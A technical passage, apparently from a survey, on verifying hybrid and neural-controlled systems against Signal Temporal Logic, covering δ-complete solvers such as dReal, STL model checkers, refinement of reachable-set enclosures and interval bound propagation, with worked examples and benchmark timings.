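If $\varphi$ is false and $\varphi^\delta$ is true, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. This overlap makes the problem decidable, because the algorithm never has to distinguish an exact zero from a very small number. The theorem covers every function that a computer can approximate to any accuracy, including polynomials, exponentials, sines, neural networks with standard activation functions, and the solutions of ordinary differential equations with Lipschitz-continuous right-hand sides (ones that change at a limited rate).

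For the sentence "some $x$ in the box has $f(x) = 0$", the proof needs only a grid. The grid is fine enough that every point in the box has a grid point where $f$ differs by less than δ/4, and we compute $f$ at each grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value has absolute value below δ/2, the true value there has absolute value below 5δ/8, so $\varphi^\delta$ is true. Otherwise, $|f|$ is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 everywhere else, so $f$ has no zero in the box and $\varphi$ is false.

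The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a general shortcut is unlikely. Checking a formula up to a tolerance δ is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability, if the formula uses only "there exists" quantifiers and is built from polynomials, exponentials and sines. If the formula also includes differential equations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

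### Pruning and splitting boxes

dReal is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic true. Instead of a grid, it uses interval arithmetic to rule out whole boxes at once. It starts with one box that contains all permitted values and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and cut away any part in which interval arithmetic proves that a constraint fails.
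2. If nothing is left, go on to the next box.
3. If something is left and the constraints still have a range wider than δ on it, split it and put both halves on the list.
4. If the range is narrower than δ, stop and return "δ-sat".

If the list runs out, the answer is "unsat". The 2012 paper gives an example with the constraint $x - y^2 = 0$, where $x$ is in $[1,2]$ and $y$ is in $[0,4]$. For $y$ in $[2,4]$, the left side lies in $[1,2]-[4,16] = [-15,-2]$, which does not contain zero, so one pruning step halves the range of $y$ to $[0,2]$. A separate Boolean solver handles "and" and "or" by choosing which constraints have to hold together.

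*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2019) extends pruning to differential equations. The solver treats the equation as a constraint on the starting state, the elapsed time and the final state. Given boxes for any two of these, it can tighten the box for the third. To tighten the starting state, it runs the equation backwards in time. The enclosures are computed by CAPD, the library that the crossing-time checker uses. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) introduced dReach in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*. It translates questions about hybrid systems into formulas for dReal.

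The loop is guaranteed to end only if the enclosures tighten as the boxes shrink. Gao and colleagues therefore require an enclosure's width to be at most proportional to the width of its box, until it falls below δ. This can fail in practice. On one system with only three variables, CAPD's enclosures blew up and dReach did not finish in a reasonable time, although another tool, Flow*, enclosed the same system tightly. Loose bounds that would make another checker return "unknown" can therefore make a δ-complete solver keep running without returning an answer.

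When the enclosures stay tight, the method can handle large formulas. The largest formula in the 2019 paper, from a model of a heart disorder, had 280 differential equations and 616 variables, and dReal took five and a half hours to solve it at δ = 0.001. A smaller δ does not always add much time. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the time from 53 to 58 seconds for an electronic oscillator, and from 0.6 to 2.2 seconds for a bouncing ball.

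### Why "unsat" is exact and "δ-sat" is not

To prove a system safe, the user gives the solver a sentence describing the violation, such as "some starting state leads to a collision within 6 seconds". "Unsat" means that this sentence is false exactly as written, which proves the system safe. "δ-sat" means only that the relaxed sentence is true, so the system either is unsafe or would be if the numbers in its description changed by at most δ.

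Take a ball whose height at time $t$ is $t - t^2$, in suitable units, for $t$ in $[0,1]$. It peaks at 0.25 when $t = 0.5$. Suppose that it must stay below a ceiling at 0.26. The violation is

$$\text{for some } t \text{ in } [0,1]:\quad t - t^2 - 0.26 \ge 0,$$

which is false, by a margin of 0.01. A simple solver that evaluates the expression as written needs small boxes to prove this because of the dependency problem: $t$ appears twice.

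With δ = 0.1, repeated halving leads to boxes such as $[0.5, 0.53125]$, on which the expression evaluates to about $[-0.042, 0.021]$. This range includes positive values, so the solver cannot discard the box. The range is also narrower than 0.1, so the solver stops and returns "δ-sat". The answer is correct under the definition of δ-sat, since every height in the box is within 0.1 of the ceiling, but it is a false alarm about the ball.

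With δ = 0.01, the solver has to keep splitting. On a box $[a, a+w]$, the upper end of the computed range is $a + w - a^2 - 0.26$, which is never more than $w - 0.01$. It is therefore negative on every box of width 1/128, about 0.008. The solver discards all these boxes and returns "unsat", which proves that the ball stays below the ceiling.

If the ceiling is at 0.24, the ball hits it, and the solver returns "δ-sat" for every δ. If the ball must never rise above 0.25, it meets the requirement, but the simple solver still raises an alarm however small δ is, because the upper bound it computes for the height over the box $[0.5, 0.5+w]$ always exceeds 0.25 by $w$. Writing the height as $0.25 - (t - 0.5)^2$, in which $t$ appears only once, removes this alarm, but solutions of differential equations rarely have such convenient formulas.

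An "unsat" verdict proves the original system safe but does not prove that it would stay safe if it were changed by δ. In the proof for the 0.26 ceiling, the relaxed violation is true at δ = 0.01 because the peak is exactly 0.01 below the ceiling. Either answer would have been correct, and the solver happened to return "unsat".

### Nested time operators

A collision check needs only "there exists": a starting state and a time at which the car touches the van. STL formulas are harder when they nest "always" and "eventually". The rotating particle violates its one-predicate specification if

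$$\exists u\ \ \exists t \in [0,\tau]\ \ \forall t' \in [t,\,t+6.284]:\ x_2(t') < 1.$$

A single moment is no longer enough to establish a violation, because the solver has to find a $u$ and a $t$ and then prove that the height stays below 1 throughout the following turn. The bay requirement in the parking example, $F_{[0,4]}G_{[0,2]}(b \ge 0)$, adds another switch between "there exists" and "for every". A violation is a starting state such that for every $t$ up to 4 there exists a $t'$ within the next 2 seconds at which the car is outside the bay.

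Each switch between "exists" and "for all" generally moves the δ-decision problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with NP. With differential equations, the worst case is already PSPACE, which contains the whole hierarchy, but the switches still make practical solving harder. The 2019 algorithms allow one switch if "for all" ranges only over time. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) allows one switch for other variables too. Its method proposes a candidate and uses counterexamples to improve it. The bay requirement has two switches, so neither method handles it directly.

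STLmc, a checker developed by Yu, Lee and Bae, avoids the nesting by considering only trajectories on which the system's modes and the truth values of all parts of the formula change at most $N$ times in total, where the user sets $N$. It treats the times of these changes as unknowns. Between consecutive changes, every part of the formula is constantly true or constantly false, so the nested operators reduce to Boolean combinations over a finite list of time stretches. The tool must still check that each predicate keeps its value throughout a stretch, but this needs only one "for all" over time. According to POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, this was the first STL model checking algorithm able to guarantee correctness up to given bounds.

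The bound $N$ is a serious restriction. An outward-spiralling particle crosses height 1 a total of 34 times within the horizon of the previous section's longer test, so $N$ would have to be at least 34. Yu, Lee and Bae's benchmarks with differential equations used an $N$ of 5. In one, STLmc took 819 seconds to verify a formula about two heated rooms over 25 time units. With a one-hour limit, solving the whole formula at once failed on all of these benchmarks, but they all finished when the tool first listed the possible sequences of events and then checked these in parallel on 25 cores.

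### Certifying a margin

STLmc strengthens the formula by tightening each predicate by a threshold ε, so that $\mu \ge 0$ becomes $\mu \ge \varepsilon$, and searches for a trajectory that violates the strengthened formula. Predicates under a negation are loosened instead, so that the formula always becomes harder to satisfy. If no such trajectory exists, every trajectory within the bounds satisfies the original formula with a robustness of at least ε. For the ball under the 0.26 ceiling, where the gap is only 0.01, the search would find a counterexample at ε = 0.02 but not at ε = 0.005. A counterexample to the strengthened formula may therefore still satisfy the original one, but only narrowly.

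The interval robustness of Baird and colleagues gives the same kind of certificate without a solver. If the lower end of the interval is a positive number $r$, every path in the tube satisfies the formula even with every predicate tightened by $r$. The interval $[0.2, 0.8]$ for the parking car certifies all margins up to 0.2 metres at once, whereas STLmc checks one ε per run. The interval method also needs no limit on the number of changes, but it needs a tight tube. If the interval contains zero, the calculation gives no candidate trajectory to examine, whereas a "δ-sat" answer includes one.

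Baird and colleagues also allow the predicates to be uncertain, for example when the size of an obstacle is known only within a range. An uncertainty of ±δ in every predicate moves each end of the robustness interval outward by at most δ, because minimum, maximum and negation never enlarge a shift. With δ = 0.1, the car's interval becomes $[0.1, 0.9]$, and the verdict is still True.

### Predicates, dynamics and timing

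A margin on the predicates is easy to interpret because it moves a boundary, such as the edge of the bay, by a known amount. That amount depends on how the user writes the predicate. With δ = 0.001, the condition $x > 0$ lets $x$ fall to −0.001, but the equivalent $1000x > 0$ lets it fall only to −0.000001.

dReach also relaxes the dynamics. In its δ-weakened version of a system, the state at the end of a continuous stretch may differ by δ from the solution of the differential equation:

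$$\Big|\,x_t - \Big(x_0 + \int_0^t f(x(s))\,ds\Big)\Big| \le \delta.$$

Jumps have their own allowance, so a bouncing ball may rebound slightly above or below the floor and at a slightly wrong speed. Gao and colleagues stress that δ limits changes to the system's description, not to its trajectories, which can move much further. If a system amplified differences as fast as the Lorenz equations do, an error of 0.001 after one jump would grow to about 1 after 7.5 time units. A "δ-sat" verdict may then rely on a path that the real system never comes near.

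As with robustness, neither kind of tolerance covers delays. The δ-weakening changes inequalities but not quantifier ranges, so a deadline written as a quantifier range stays exact. To allow for a start up to 1 second late, the user can shorten the 4-second deadline in the parking formula to 3 seconds.

### Neural controllers checked with dReal

The same theory applies to network controllers, because a network is a composition of computable functions. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used dReal to check a car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The network takes the car's distance from the path and its heading error as inputs and outputs the steering. It has one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons with the smooth activation function tanh.

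Instead of computing a reachable tube, they looked for a barrier certificate: a function $B$ of the state that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and falling along the dynamics wherever $B = 0$. No path can cross from the negative side to the positive side, so the car is safe for unlimited time. The method has three stages:

1. Fit a quadratic function $W$ to simulated runs so that it falls along them.
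2. Let dReal search for a state at which $W$ does not fall. If it returns one, simulate from there, refit $W$ and try again.
3. When dReal returns "unsat", choose a level $\ell$ so that $B = W - \ell$ separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and check the separation with two more queries.

The starting states had a distance error of up to 1 and a heading error of up to π/16. A state was unsafe if its distance error was above 5 or its heading error was almost π/2 or more. The times are averages over 30 runs.

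| Hidden neurons | One dReal query in stage 2 (s) | Whole procedure (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 55 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 35 |
| 300 | 379.8 | 746 |
| 500 | 379.4 | 643 |
| 700 | 19.1 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 50.4 | 153 |

The largest network took a fifth as long as the one with 300 neurons. Tuncali and colleagues attribute such slow cases to dReal's heuristics for splitting boxes. The state has only two variables to split, which probably matters more than the number of neurons. Using a single hidden layer also makes the test easier, since the number of boxes needed for a given tolerance can rise steeply with depth. The model simplifies the task further by letting the network steer continuously, whereas a real digital controller holds its output between readings.

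The search in stage 2 counts a state as a violation if the rate of change of $W$ is at least $-10^{-6}$. "Unsat" therefore proves that $W$ falls faster than $10^{-6}$ at every state in the search region, so this tolerance makes the proof stricter. The search leaves out the starting rectangle, which contains the target state where the car is on the path and $W$ stops falling.

Proofs of stability cannot leave out the target state so easily. They use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions, using a learner that reduces violations of these conditions and a dReal-based falsifier that searches for new ones. According to *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), its controllers were linear, so only the Lyapunov function was a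 neural network. The 2021 paper uses neural networks for both the controller and the Lyapunov function, as do *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) and *Neural-NPV Control* (2026).

Recent work has moved to verifiers that run on graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) says that SMT solvers such as dReal typically scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware. Like dReal, α,β-CROWN discards and splits boxes, but it bounds the whole expression with linear functions of the input instead of plain intervals, and can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time. It accepts general combinations of plant, controller and certificate, including deep networks. The control properties in the tutorial are mainly stability and safety conditions over a region of states,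 which need no nested time operators.

### Can a tolerance hide a failure?

If the user encodes the violation, the tolerance in δ-complete checking can cause false alarms but not missed violations. A violation of any size, even one smaller than δ, makes the sentence true and so rules out "unsat".

The δ-perturbation can hide a failure if the user encodes the requirement, rather than its violation, and takes "δ-sat" as success. This mistake is easy to make in controller design, where the natural query is whether some parameters exist for which every state behaves well. A "δ-sat" answer then gives parameters that meet a relaxed requirement. Showing that they meet the original requirement takes a second query, which searches for violations of it.

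The condition itself can also include a tolerance. In a simplified stability example, Li and colleagues require $V(x') - V(x) + 0.1\,V(x) < 10^{-6}$, where $x'$ is the next state and $V$ the Lyapunov function. The right side must be positive because the left side is zero at the target. The condition rearranges to $V(x') < 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$, which guarantees a decrease in $V$ only where $V(x)$ is at least $10^{-5}$. As long as the state stays in the region checked, the condition proves that the state approaches a small neighbourhood of the target, but not the target itself. This is a weaker result than stability, though it may be enough for a robot.

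Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat alarms by arguing that physical systems always undergo slight disturbances, so a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny change should count as unsafe. This argument is convincing when δ is comparable to real sensor or modelling errors, but less so when the relaxed system does something physically impossible, like the apparently spurious second contact that dReal reported for the ball and the table.

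By the same argument, "unsat" alone is not enough, because it covers only the exact equations. To cover known errors, the user has to encode them in the violation being checked, either as extra ranges for uncertain parameters or as a stronger requirement, and get "unsat" for that harder problem.

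## Refining an oscillator's enclosure only where the verdict is in doubt

An alternative to relaxing the problem by δ, which changes what a checker proves, is to tighten the tube. Recomputing the whole tube with shorter time steps can do this, but it wastes most of the effort if only a few steps caused the undefined verdict. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a checker that traces an undefined verdict back to particular steps and recomputes only those.

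The solver, DynIbex, sets the length of each step to meet an error limit, without regard to the formula. When a step is long, the box that encloses it may overlap a forbidden region that every path avoids. If the box lies across the edge of a target region, the moment of entry is uncertain by up to the length of the step, which matters when a deadline starts from that moment. Using very short steps everywhere would be slow and can even loosen the tube, because each step adds a little error.

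### Three truth values

Each predicate corresponds to the region of states in which it holds. The checker compares the box for a time step with this region and assigns one of three values:

- **1** if the box lies entirely inside the region,
- **0** if the box and the region do not overlap,
- **[0,1]** otherwise.

Here $[0,1]$ is a Boolean interval, the set of both truth values, not a range of numbers. A logical operation on Boolean intervals returns the set of results from every combination of their values. For example, $0 \wedge [0,1] = 0$ and $1 \vee [0,1] = 1$, but $1 \wedge [0,1]$ and $0 \vee [0,1]$ are both $[0,1]$. An undecided part of a formula therefore doesn't matter if another part settles the result. Unlike the crossing-time search for the rotating particle, this method doesn't require proof that a path crosses a boundary exactly once. When a path meets a boundary nearly tangentially,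 the truth value is $[0,1]$ for a short time, and the evaluation continues.

"Until" takes more care, because its first condition must hold without a break. Take the weaker parking requirement, $(c-1 \ge 0)\,U_{[0,4]}\,(b \ge 0)$, under which the car keeps its distance from the van until it enters the bay. Suppose that the tube gives these values:

| Time (s) | 0–2 | 2–2.5 | 2.5–3 | 3–3.5 | 3.5–6 |
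|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1 | [0,1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| In the bay | 0 | 0 | 0 | [0,1] | 1 |
| "Until" formula | [0,1] | [0,1] | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The checker gets the last row by intersecting and shifting stretches of time, as the crossing-time checker does, but it does so twice. To find when the formula certainly holds, it uses only the stretches when each condition certainly holds. The car certainly keeps its distance from 2.5 to 6 seconds and is certainly in the bay from 3.5 to 6, so these stretches overlap from 3.5 to 6. The checker moves the start of the overlap back by the 4-second deadline, then cuts the result down to the stretch when the car certainly keeps its distance, which gives 2.5 to 6.

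To find when the formula could hold, the checker joins neighbouring certain and doubtful stretches. The car may keep its distance from 0 to 6 seconds, so the same operations show that the formula could hold throughout that time. The formula's value is therefore $[0,1]$ from 0 to 2.5 seconds. Without the joining, the doubtful half second would split the first condition, and the checker would wrongly report a violation at time 0.

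### Tracing the doubt to its source

Each doubtful stretch has a marker that lists the numbered boxes causing the doubt. For a predicate, these are the boxes that lie partly inside its region. The checker passes the markers up through the formula. When it evaluates "or", it drops a marker if the other side is certainly true, keeps it if the other side is certainly false, and merges the two lists if both sides are in doubt. "Not" leaves markers unchanged, and "until" merges the lists of the stretches it combines.

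If the tube ends before the formula's horizon, the checker fills the missing time with $[0,1]$ and marks it with a negative number, which no box has. Refinement then works as follows:

1. Evaluate the formula on the current tube and stop if no markers remain.
2. Halve the time interval of each marked box and compute two tighter boxes in its place, using an additional integration method.
3. If a marker contains the negative number, extend the tube by a fixed time.
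4. Repeat until the verdict is definite or the process reaches a stopping threshold.

In the parking example, the marker at time 0 lists the boxes from 2 to 2.5 seconds, where the distance is in doubt, and those from 3 to 3.5 seconds, where the arrival is in doubt. The second group does not need refining, because the car is certainly in the bay from 3.5 seconds, before the deadline, so the distance alone decides the verdict. Besset and colleagues acknowledge that a merged marker applies to a whole stretch even if some of its boxes affect only part of it, which can trigger needless refinement in early rounds. *Fast Constraint Extraction for Corrective Control under STL Specifications* (Besset, Tillet and colleagues, 2026) later worked out which subsets of the marked boxes are enough to settle a verdict, with the aim of correcting the controller's inputs.

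### The Van der Pol oscillator

The test case is the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables that settles into a repeating cycle:

$$\dot x = y,\qquad \dot y = \mu(1-x^2)\,y - x.$$

The formula uses three rectangular regions, $p$, $q$ and $w$:

$$G_{[0,1]}\Big(G_{[0,2]}\,\neg p\ \wedge\ \big(q \Rightarrow F_{[1,2]}\,w\big)\Big).$$

The state must stay out of $p$ for 3 seconds. Whenever it is in $q$ during the first second, it must be in $w$ at some time between 1 and 2 seconds later. The tube covers 10 seconds and the formula's horizon is 3 seconds, so the checker can evaluate the formula from any starting time between 0 and 7 seconds.

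On the first tube, the verdict was undefined for 4.5 of these 7 seconds. Refinement reduced this to 0.5 seconds and proved that the formula holds for the other 6.5. Tighter boxes removed an apparent contact with $p$, and shorter steps narrowed down the time of entry into $q$, which starts the deadline for $w$. The verdict for the remaining half second could be undefined because of overestimation, or because some trajectories starting at those times satisfy the formula and others violate it. According to the markers, the doubt after 7 seconds came from the end of the tube.

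Besset and colleagues compared the markers with blind refinement, which recomputes the whole tube more precisely. They ran blind refinement in DynIbex and in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. For each method, they reported the fastest run that gave a definite verdict.

| Starting time | Method | Computing the tube (s) | Checking the formula (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 s | Markers, DynIbex | 0.485 | 0.222 | 0.707 |
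| 2.63 s | Blind, DynIbex | 3.37 | 0.15 | 3.52 |
| 3 s | Markers, DynIbex | 0.600 | 0.156 | 0.756 |
| 3 s | Blind, DynIbex | 4.0 | 0.15 | 4.15 |
| 3 s | Blind, CORA | 11.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 |

A starting time of 2.63 seconds is among the hardest to decide. Refining the oscillator's enclosure everywhere required an error limit 100,000 times as strict and a higher-order method. Using markers to refine it only where the verdict was in doubt made the whole check five times as fast. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026) report a sevenfold speedup in *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, but that figure matches only the time spent computing the enclosure.

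At the easier starting time of 3 seconds, the markers were 21 times as fast as CORA. Much of that gap comes from the software, because blind refinement was already almost four times as fast in DynIbex as in CORA. The markers account for the remaining factor of about 5.5. These results come from one formula and one system with two variables. The saving would probably be smaller for a formula that leaves most of the tube in doubt, because the checker would have to refine most of the boxes.

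### "Unknown" and "inconclusive"

CORA's check comes from Lercher and Althoff's *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2024), which distinguishes the two kinds of doubt with a fourth truth value instead of a marker. "Unknown" means the computed sets contain both satisfying and violating states. "Inconclusive" means the solver has not yet computed the part of the tube that would decide the verdict.

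The algorithm combines values by evaluating each operator twice, once with every doubtful value set to false and once with every doubtful value set to true. If the results agree, the doubtful values don't affect the result. The algorithm repeats this as the tube grows and stops as soon as the verdict is conclusive.

In their introductory example, $x$ starts between −0.5 and 0.5, grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second, and has to exceed 1 within 5 seconds. The verdict is inconclusive after 1 second of simulated time but true after 1.8 seconds, so the solver can skip the remaining 3.2 seconds.

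The distinction is useful for a bouncing ball that starts at a height between 0.95 and 1.05 metres. One formula requires the ball to keep falling until it is less than 1 centimetre above the ground. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the verdict was "unknown" after less than a second of simulated time, so a longer tube would not have helped. Steps of 0.002 seconds gave a proof, probably because the ball falls less than 1 centimetre in that time just before it lands. In 0.01 seconds it falls more than 4 centimetres, which makes the box for one step taller than the 1-centimetre band.

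Unlike the markers, the fourth truth value doesn't identify which steps need refinement. The check is still practical for larger nonlinear systems. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) used it in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* to verify a quadrotor, a gene network and an enzyme model, with 6 to 12 state variables. In all three, trajectories from different starting states settle into similar behaviour, which suits the method because, according to Lercher and Althoff, it works best when all executions behave roughly alike.

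### An exact tube that gives no verdict

In their 2026 talk, Besset and colleagues list four causes of an undefined verdict: time steps that are too long, a tube that is too short, overestimation of the reachable sets, and inherent ambiguity. Halving the steps removes the first cause, and extending the tube removes the second.

Halving removes only some of the overestimation. A local recomputation starts from the set the solver stored at the beginning of the step, so it cannot undo excess width from earlier steps, such as wrapping. CORA's sets were also too loose for Lercher and Althoff to verify a property of a nine-variable genetic oscillator. Wright and Stark had verified the property with another solver, but Lercher and Althoff's proof succeeded only after they relaxed a constant in the formula from 0.032 to 0.04. Halving also cannot resolve inherent ambiguity, where some trajectories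 satisfy the specification and others violate it.

A verdict can also fail without any of these causes. Suppose that points move along a line at speed 1, starting from every position between 0 and 1, and that each must at some time lie between 5 and 5.5:

$$F_{[0,6]}\,(5 \le x \le 5.5).$$

A point that starts at $s$ is inside the region from time $5-s$ to time $5.5-s$, so every point satisfies the formula. The exact reachable set at time $t$ is $[t,\,t+1]$, which never fits inside the region because it is twice as wide. The predicate is 0 until time 4, $[0,1]$ from then until 5.5, and 0 afterwards, so the "eventually" formula has the value $[0,1]$. The refinement loop would mark the boxes from 4 to 5.5 seconds and keep halving them until it reached the stopping threshold.

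Interval robustness has the same problem. Every trajectory passes through the middle of the region, so each has a robustness of 0.25. But the best time for the whole set is 4.75, when the set is $[4.75,\,5.75]$ and the lower end of the robustness interval is $-0.25$.

The failure comes from the order of two quantifiers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{formula:}&\quad \text{for every trajectory there is a time } t \text{ with } x(t) \text{ in the region}\\
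\text{tube test:}&\quad \text{there is a time } t \text{ such that, for every trajectory, } x(t) \text{ is in the region}
\end{aligned}
$$

The tube test is stricter than the formula because it requires a single time at which all trajectories are in the region, whereas the formula lets each trajectory enter at its own time. Passing the test therefore proves the formula, but failing it doesn't show that the formula is false. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2016), attribute this gap to paths that the system cannot follow, which even an exact tube can contain. In the example, one such path moves along the lower edge of the tube until time 4.75, then jumps from position 4.75 to 5.75 and continues along the upper edge. It stays in the tube but never enters the region. A test based only on the tube cannot rule this path out, because the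 tube records only which positions are possible at each time.

Roehm and colleagues built reachset temporal logic (RTL) for this kind of test. Its basic statement, $A\varrho$, means that every state in a reachable set satisfies the condition $\varrho$. To check an STL formula, they rewrite it in terms of the tube's time points and the intervals between them, then arrange it as an "and" of "or" statements. This keeps alternatives about the same moment together. Interval robustness left the formula "in the bay or not in the bay" undecided. In RTL it becomes $A(b \ge 0 \vee b < 0)$, which is true of any set.

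Their paper proves that, for formulas that can be written exactly on the time grid, RTL succeeds whenever every path in the tube satisfies the formula. RTL therefore removes looseness caused by how the formula is written. It still fails for the moving points, because the path with the jump is in the tube. Checking an RTL formula adds little time. In a test where a car had to stay above a given speed until it had crossed a junction, computing the tube took 3.8 seconds and checking the formula took 0.15 seconds.

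### Splitting the starting positions

Partitioning the starting positions into $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ fixes the example because each piece can be checked at its own time. The first piece occupies exactly $[5, 5.5]$ at time 5, and the second does so at time 4.5.

A computed box covers a whole step rather than an instant, so the pieces need to be somewhat smaller in practice. If a piece has width $w$ and a step has length $h$, the box has width $w + h$, and it can fit inside the region only if

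$$w + h \le 0.5.$$

Shorter steps reduce $h$, and partitioning reduces $w$. Without partitioning, $w = 1$, and no step is short enough for the box to fit inside the region. With four pieces of width 0.25 and steps of 0.1, the boxes are 0.35 wide, and each piece's box fits inside the region during at least one step.

Lercher and Althoff recommend partitioning when different starting states lead to very different behaviour. Partitioning can also resolve inherent ambiguity. For hybrid systems, they also follow the trajectories after each jump in a separate branch. If the specification is true in every branch, the overall verdict is true.

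Splitting the starting states helps less when a time-varying disturbance causes the spread, because even trajectories from a single starting state then drift apart. The user or the program also has to decide where to split them.

### Recording which starting states satisfy each predicate

Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, make the cuts follow from the formula. Their verifier stores each reachable set as a zonotope, which is a centre $c$ plus a sum of fixed vectors $g_i$ with adjustable factors:

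$$\Big\{\,c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, g_i\ :\ -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\Big\}.$$

Some of the factors describe the starting state, others describe the uncertain input during each time step, and others cover approximation errors. The starting-state and input factors keep their meaning throughout the calculation, so the same values describe one trajectory at every time. The verifier can therefore turn each predicate into a condition on the starting state and the inputs.

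The moving points need only one factor, because a starting position between 0 and 1 is $0.5 + 0.5\alpha$. At time $t$, the position is $x(t) = t + 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$, which lies in the region exactly when

$$9 - 2t\ \le\ \alpha\ \le\ 10 - 2t.$$

This covers all $\alpha$ from −1 to 0 at time 5, and all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 at time 4.5. Every starting position therefore satisfies the predicate at one of the two times. The pieces are the same as in the partition above, but the calculation produces them with no cuts specified in advance.

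The verifier tracks the set of values that might violate each condition. For "or" and "eventually", it intersects these sets, because a trajectory fails only if every alternative fails. For "and" and "always", it takes their union. If the final set is empty, the formula holds. In the example, the values that fail at time 5 are all positive and those that fail at time 4.5 are all negative, so no value fails at both times.

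The verifier starts with a single time step as long as the whole horizon and halves the step after each failed attempt. In each round, it also checks the negated formula and searches for a starting state and inputs that certainly violate the original. If it finds them, it returns the resulting trajectory as a counterexample.

For linear systems, $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, Kochdumper and Bak prove that this loop always ends with the right answer if the problem is decidable. This is because all three sources of error vanish as the time step shrinks: overestimating the reachable sets, rewriting the formula on a time grid, and treating the input as constant during each step. The problem is undecidable when the reachable set lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula, and the loop then runs forever.

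One of their tests poses the same difficulty as the moving points. A mobile robot must visit one region within 4 seconds, be in a second region exactly 6 seconds later, and avoid a third throughout. Its starting position is uncertain by 0.1 metres in each direction, and disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s² act on it along each axis. The reachable set never fits inside the first region, so RTL fails however tight the tube is. The new verifier proved the formula in 2.89 seconds.

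The method also handles large linear systems. In a benchmark with 1,000 state variables, the formula required one variable either to stay above 0.07 from 3 to 4 seconds or to fall below 0.07 at some time between 4 and 6 seconds. Neither alternative holds for the whole reachable set, but every starting state that violates the first satisfies the second. The proof took 52.8 seconds. When the second window ended at 5 seconds instead of 6, the formula was false, and the verifier found a counterexample in 50.8 seconds. The verifier decided all 12 benchmark problems correctly, each in less than a minute, whereas RTL classified all of them as violated.

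Kochdumper and Bak also compared their verifier with STLmc, the solver-based checker that limits the number of changes along a trajectory. On a simple system with a constant unknown input, STLmc took 1,462 seconds and their verifier took 0.25 seconds. STLmc did not finish the robot problem or the larger benchmarks within an hour.

The convergence guarantee does not extend to nonlinear systems, which include most loops with a neural controller. Some solvers for nonlinear equations keep the link to the starting state, but the sets of violating factors then have curved boundaries, so checking whether they are empty takes more computation. The automatic tuning available for these solvers also doesn't guarantee that the enclosure converges to the exact reachable set, so the halving loop could continue indefinitely even on a problem with a clear answer.

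## How interval bounds grow through a ten-layer network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to bound a neural controller's output over a box of states. It carries the box through the network one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias vector $b$, and applies the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

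Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, a list of half-widths. The matrix and bias turn these into

$$c' = Wc + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values allow for the worst case, in which all the inputs move a unit's sum in the same direction. ReLU never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each interval: $[l,u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l),\,\max(0,u)]$.

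For a single layer, these rules give the smallest possible box. The looseness comes from using one layer's box as the next layer's input.

### Ten layers by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and ten layers with two units each. Every layer has the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The biases are $(2,2)$ in layer 1 and $(0,2^k)$ in each later layer $k$. They are just large enough to keep every interval at or above zero, so ReLU never changes anything and the network is linear on this box.

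All entries of $|W|$ are 1, so each layer adds the two radii, which doubles them. After ten layers the computed radius is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The true radius is $2^5 = 32$ because $W^2 = 2I$, so every two layers multiply the input by 2.

| Layers | True radius | IBP radius | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 times |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 8 times |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 16 times |
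| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 times |

Each output lies in $[992, 1056]$, but IBP gives $[0, 2048]$. If the first output must be at least 900, the network meets this requirement with a margin of 92, but IBP returns no verdict.

The loss of precision is an instance of the dependency problem. Apart from biases, the units of the first layer compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$. The next layer adds these, so $x_2$ cancels and the result is $2x_1$, which has range $[-2,2]$. IBP keeps only the range of each unit, $[-2,2]$ in both cases, so it can't account for the cancellation and gets $[-4,4]$.

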